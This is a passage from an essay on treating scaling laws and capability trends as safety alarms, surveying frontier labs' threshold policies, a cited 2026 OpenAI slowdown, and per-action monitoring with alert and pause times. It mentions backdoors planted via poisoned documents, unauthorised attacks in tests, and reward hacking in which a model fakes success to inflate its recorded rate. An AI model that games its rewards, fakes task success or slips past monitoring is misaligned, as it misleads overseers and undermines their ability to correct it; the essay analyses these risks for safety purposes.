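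The most important gap for the debate sketch, which the reply acknowledges, is that the study compares separate attempts at the same question and doesn't measure whether errors within one attempt are correlated. An agent might pursue a different wrong aim in each run. Its errors would then look random across runs, even though all the errors within a run could serve the same aim. The distinction hardly matters for the water company, because either a random or a deliberate error would flood the valley.

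### Scaling laws as alarms

An average that can't rule out rare failures may still be useful as a warning. A normal pressure reading doesn't prove that a vessel's welds are sound, but an unexpected one is a good reason to stop and inspect the vessel. If a team's loss forecasts are usually accurate to within 0.2% and a new run's final loss is 1% above the forecast, something has probably gone wrong with the data, code or settings.

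Trends in ability can give earlier warning. If a measure of ability doubles every four months, and a developer considers eight times the present level dangerous, it has a year to prepare. If progress then doubles in speed, it has only six months, and a developer that tests once a year could reach that level before its next test.

Current safety policies use this idea mainly for abilities. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most companies' policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and compare test results with those thresholds. Nine of the policies also cover how often to test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes "early warning evaluations", each with an "alert threshold" to show when a model may be close to a critical level. The company also planned to test any model that might be an exceptional advance on earlier ones.

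In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, a set of thresholds that apply earlier than its existing ones. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, they trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research partly as a departure from a trend. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if progress in overall AI ability reached both twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause.

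Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at twice that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The policy lets Anthropic act on expected as well as observed acceleration, because waiting to observe it would leave less time to respond. But three generations of models provide very few data points for judging what rate is normal.

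An alarm does little good unless someone acts on it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version recommends more ambitious safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 in response to test results and an incident, not a forecast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that recent tests of Astra and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as the reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its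 latest models intended for release, and it was holding back its largest planned run while it trained and tested at smaller scale.

That last step resembles the method behind scaling laws, with behaviour in place of loss. It gives good warning only if misbehaviour in small runs predicts misbehaviour in large ones. Unauthorised attacks jumped between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in AISI's tests, which is a reason for caution.

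### Failures that leave the curve unchanged

Monitoring average loss would miss many dangerous failures. A backdoor planted with 250 documents would hardly change the average, and neither would a severe failure on one input in a million.

Other failures can make a curve look better. In reward hacking, for example, a model earns high rewards without achieving what its developers intended. OpenAI lists this among the misbehaviours that become riskier as models gain ability. If a model honestly completes 80% of its tasks and learns to fake success on half of the rest, its recorded success rate rises to 90%. A forecaster might have predicted that 90% correctly if earlier models had cheated in the same way.

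An alarm that goes off is much more informative than one that stays silent. Suppose one training run in 100 produces a dangerous fault, and an alarm that triggers when loss departs from its forecast goes off in 10% of those runs and 1% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of a dangerous fault rises from 1% to about 9%, which is a good reason to stop and test. If the alarm stays silent, the probability falls only to 0.91%, so a run that matched its forecast adds almost nothing to a safety case.

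To catch the other failures, developers have to check individual actions. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for models at least as capable as Sol during training and tests that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

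These times help determine whether the stakes are low in Christiano's sense, because they affect how much a system can do before anyone corrects it. A thousand agents that each act every ten seconds would take 360,000 actions in an hour. An average error rate would be enough for a safety case only if the errors among those actions could not add up to a disaster.
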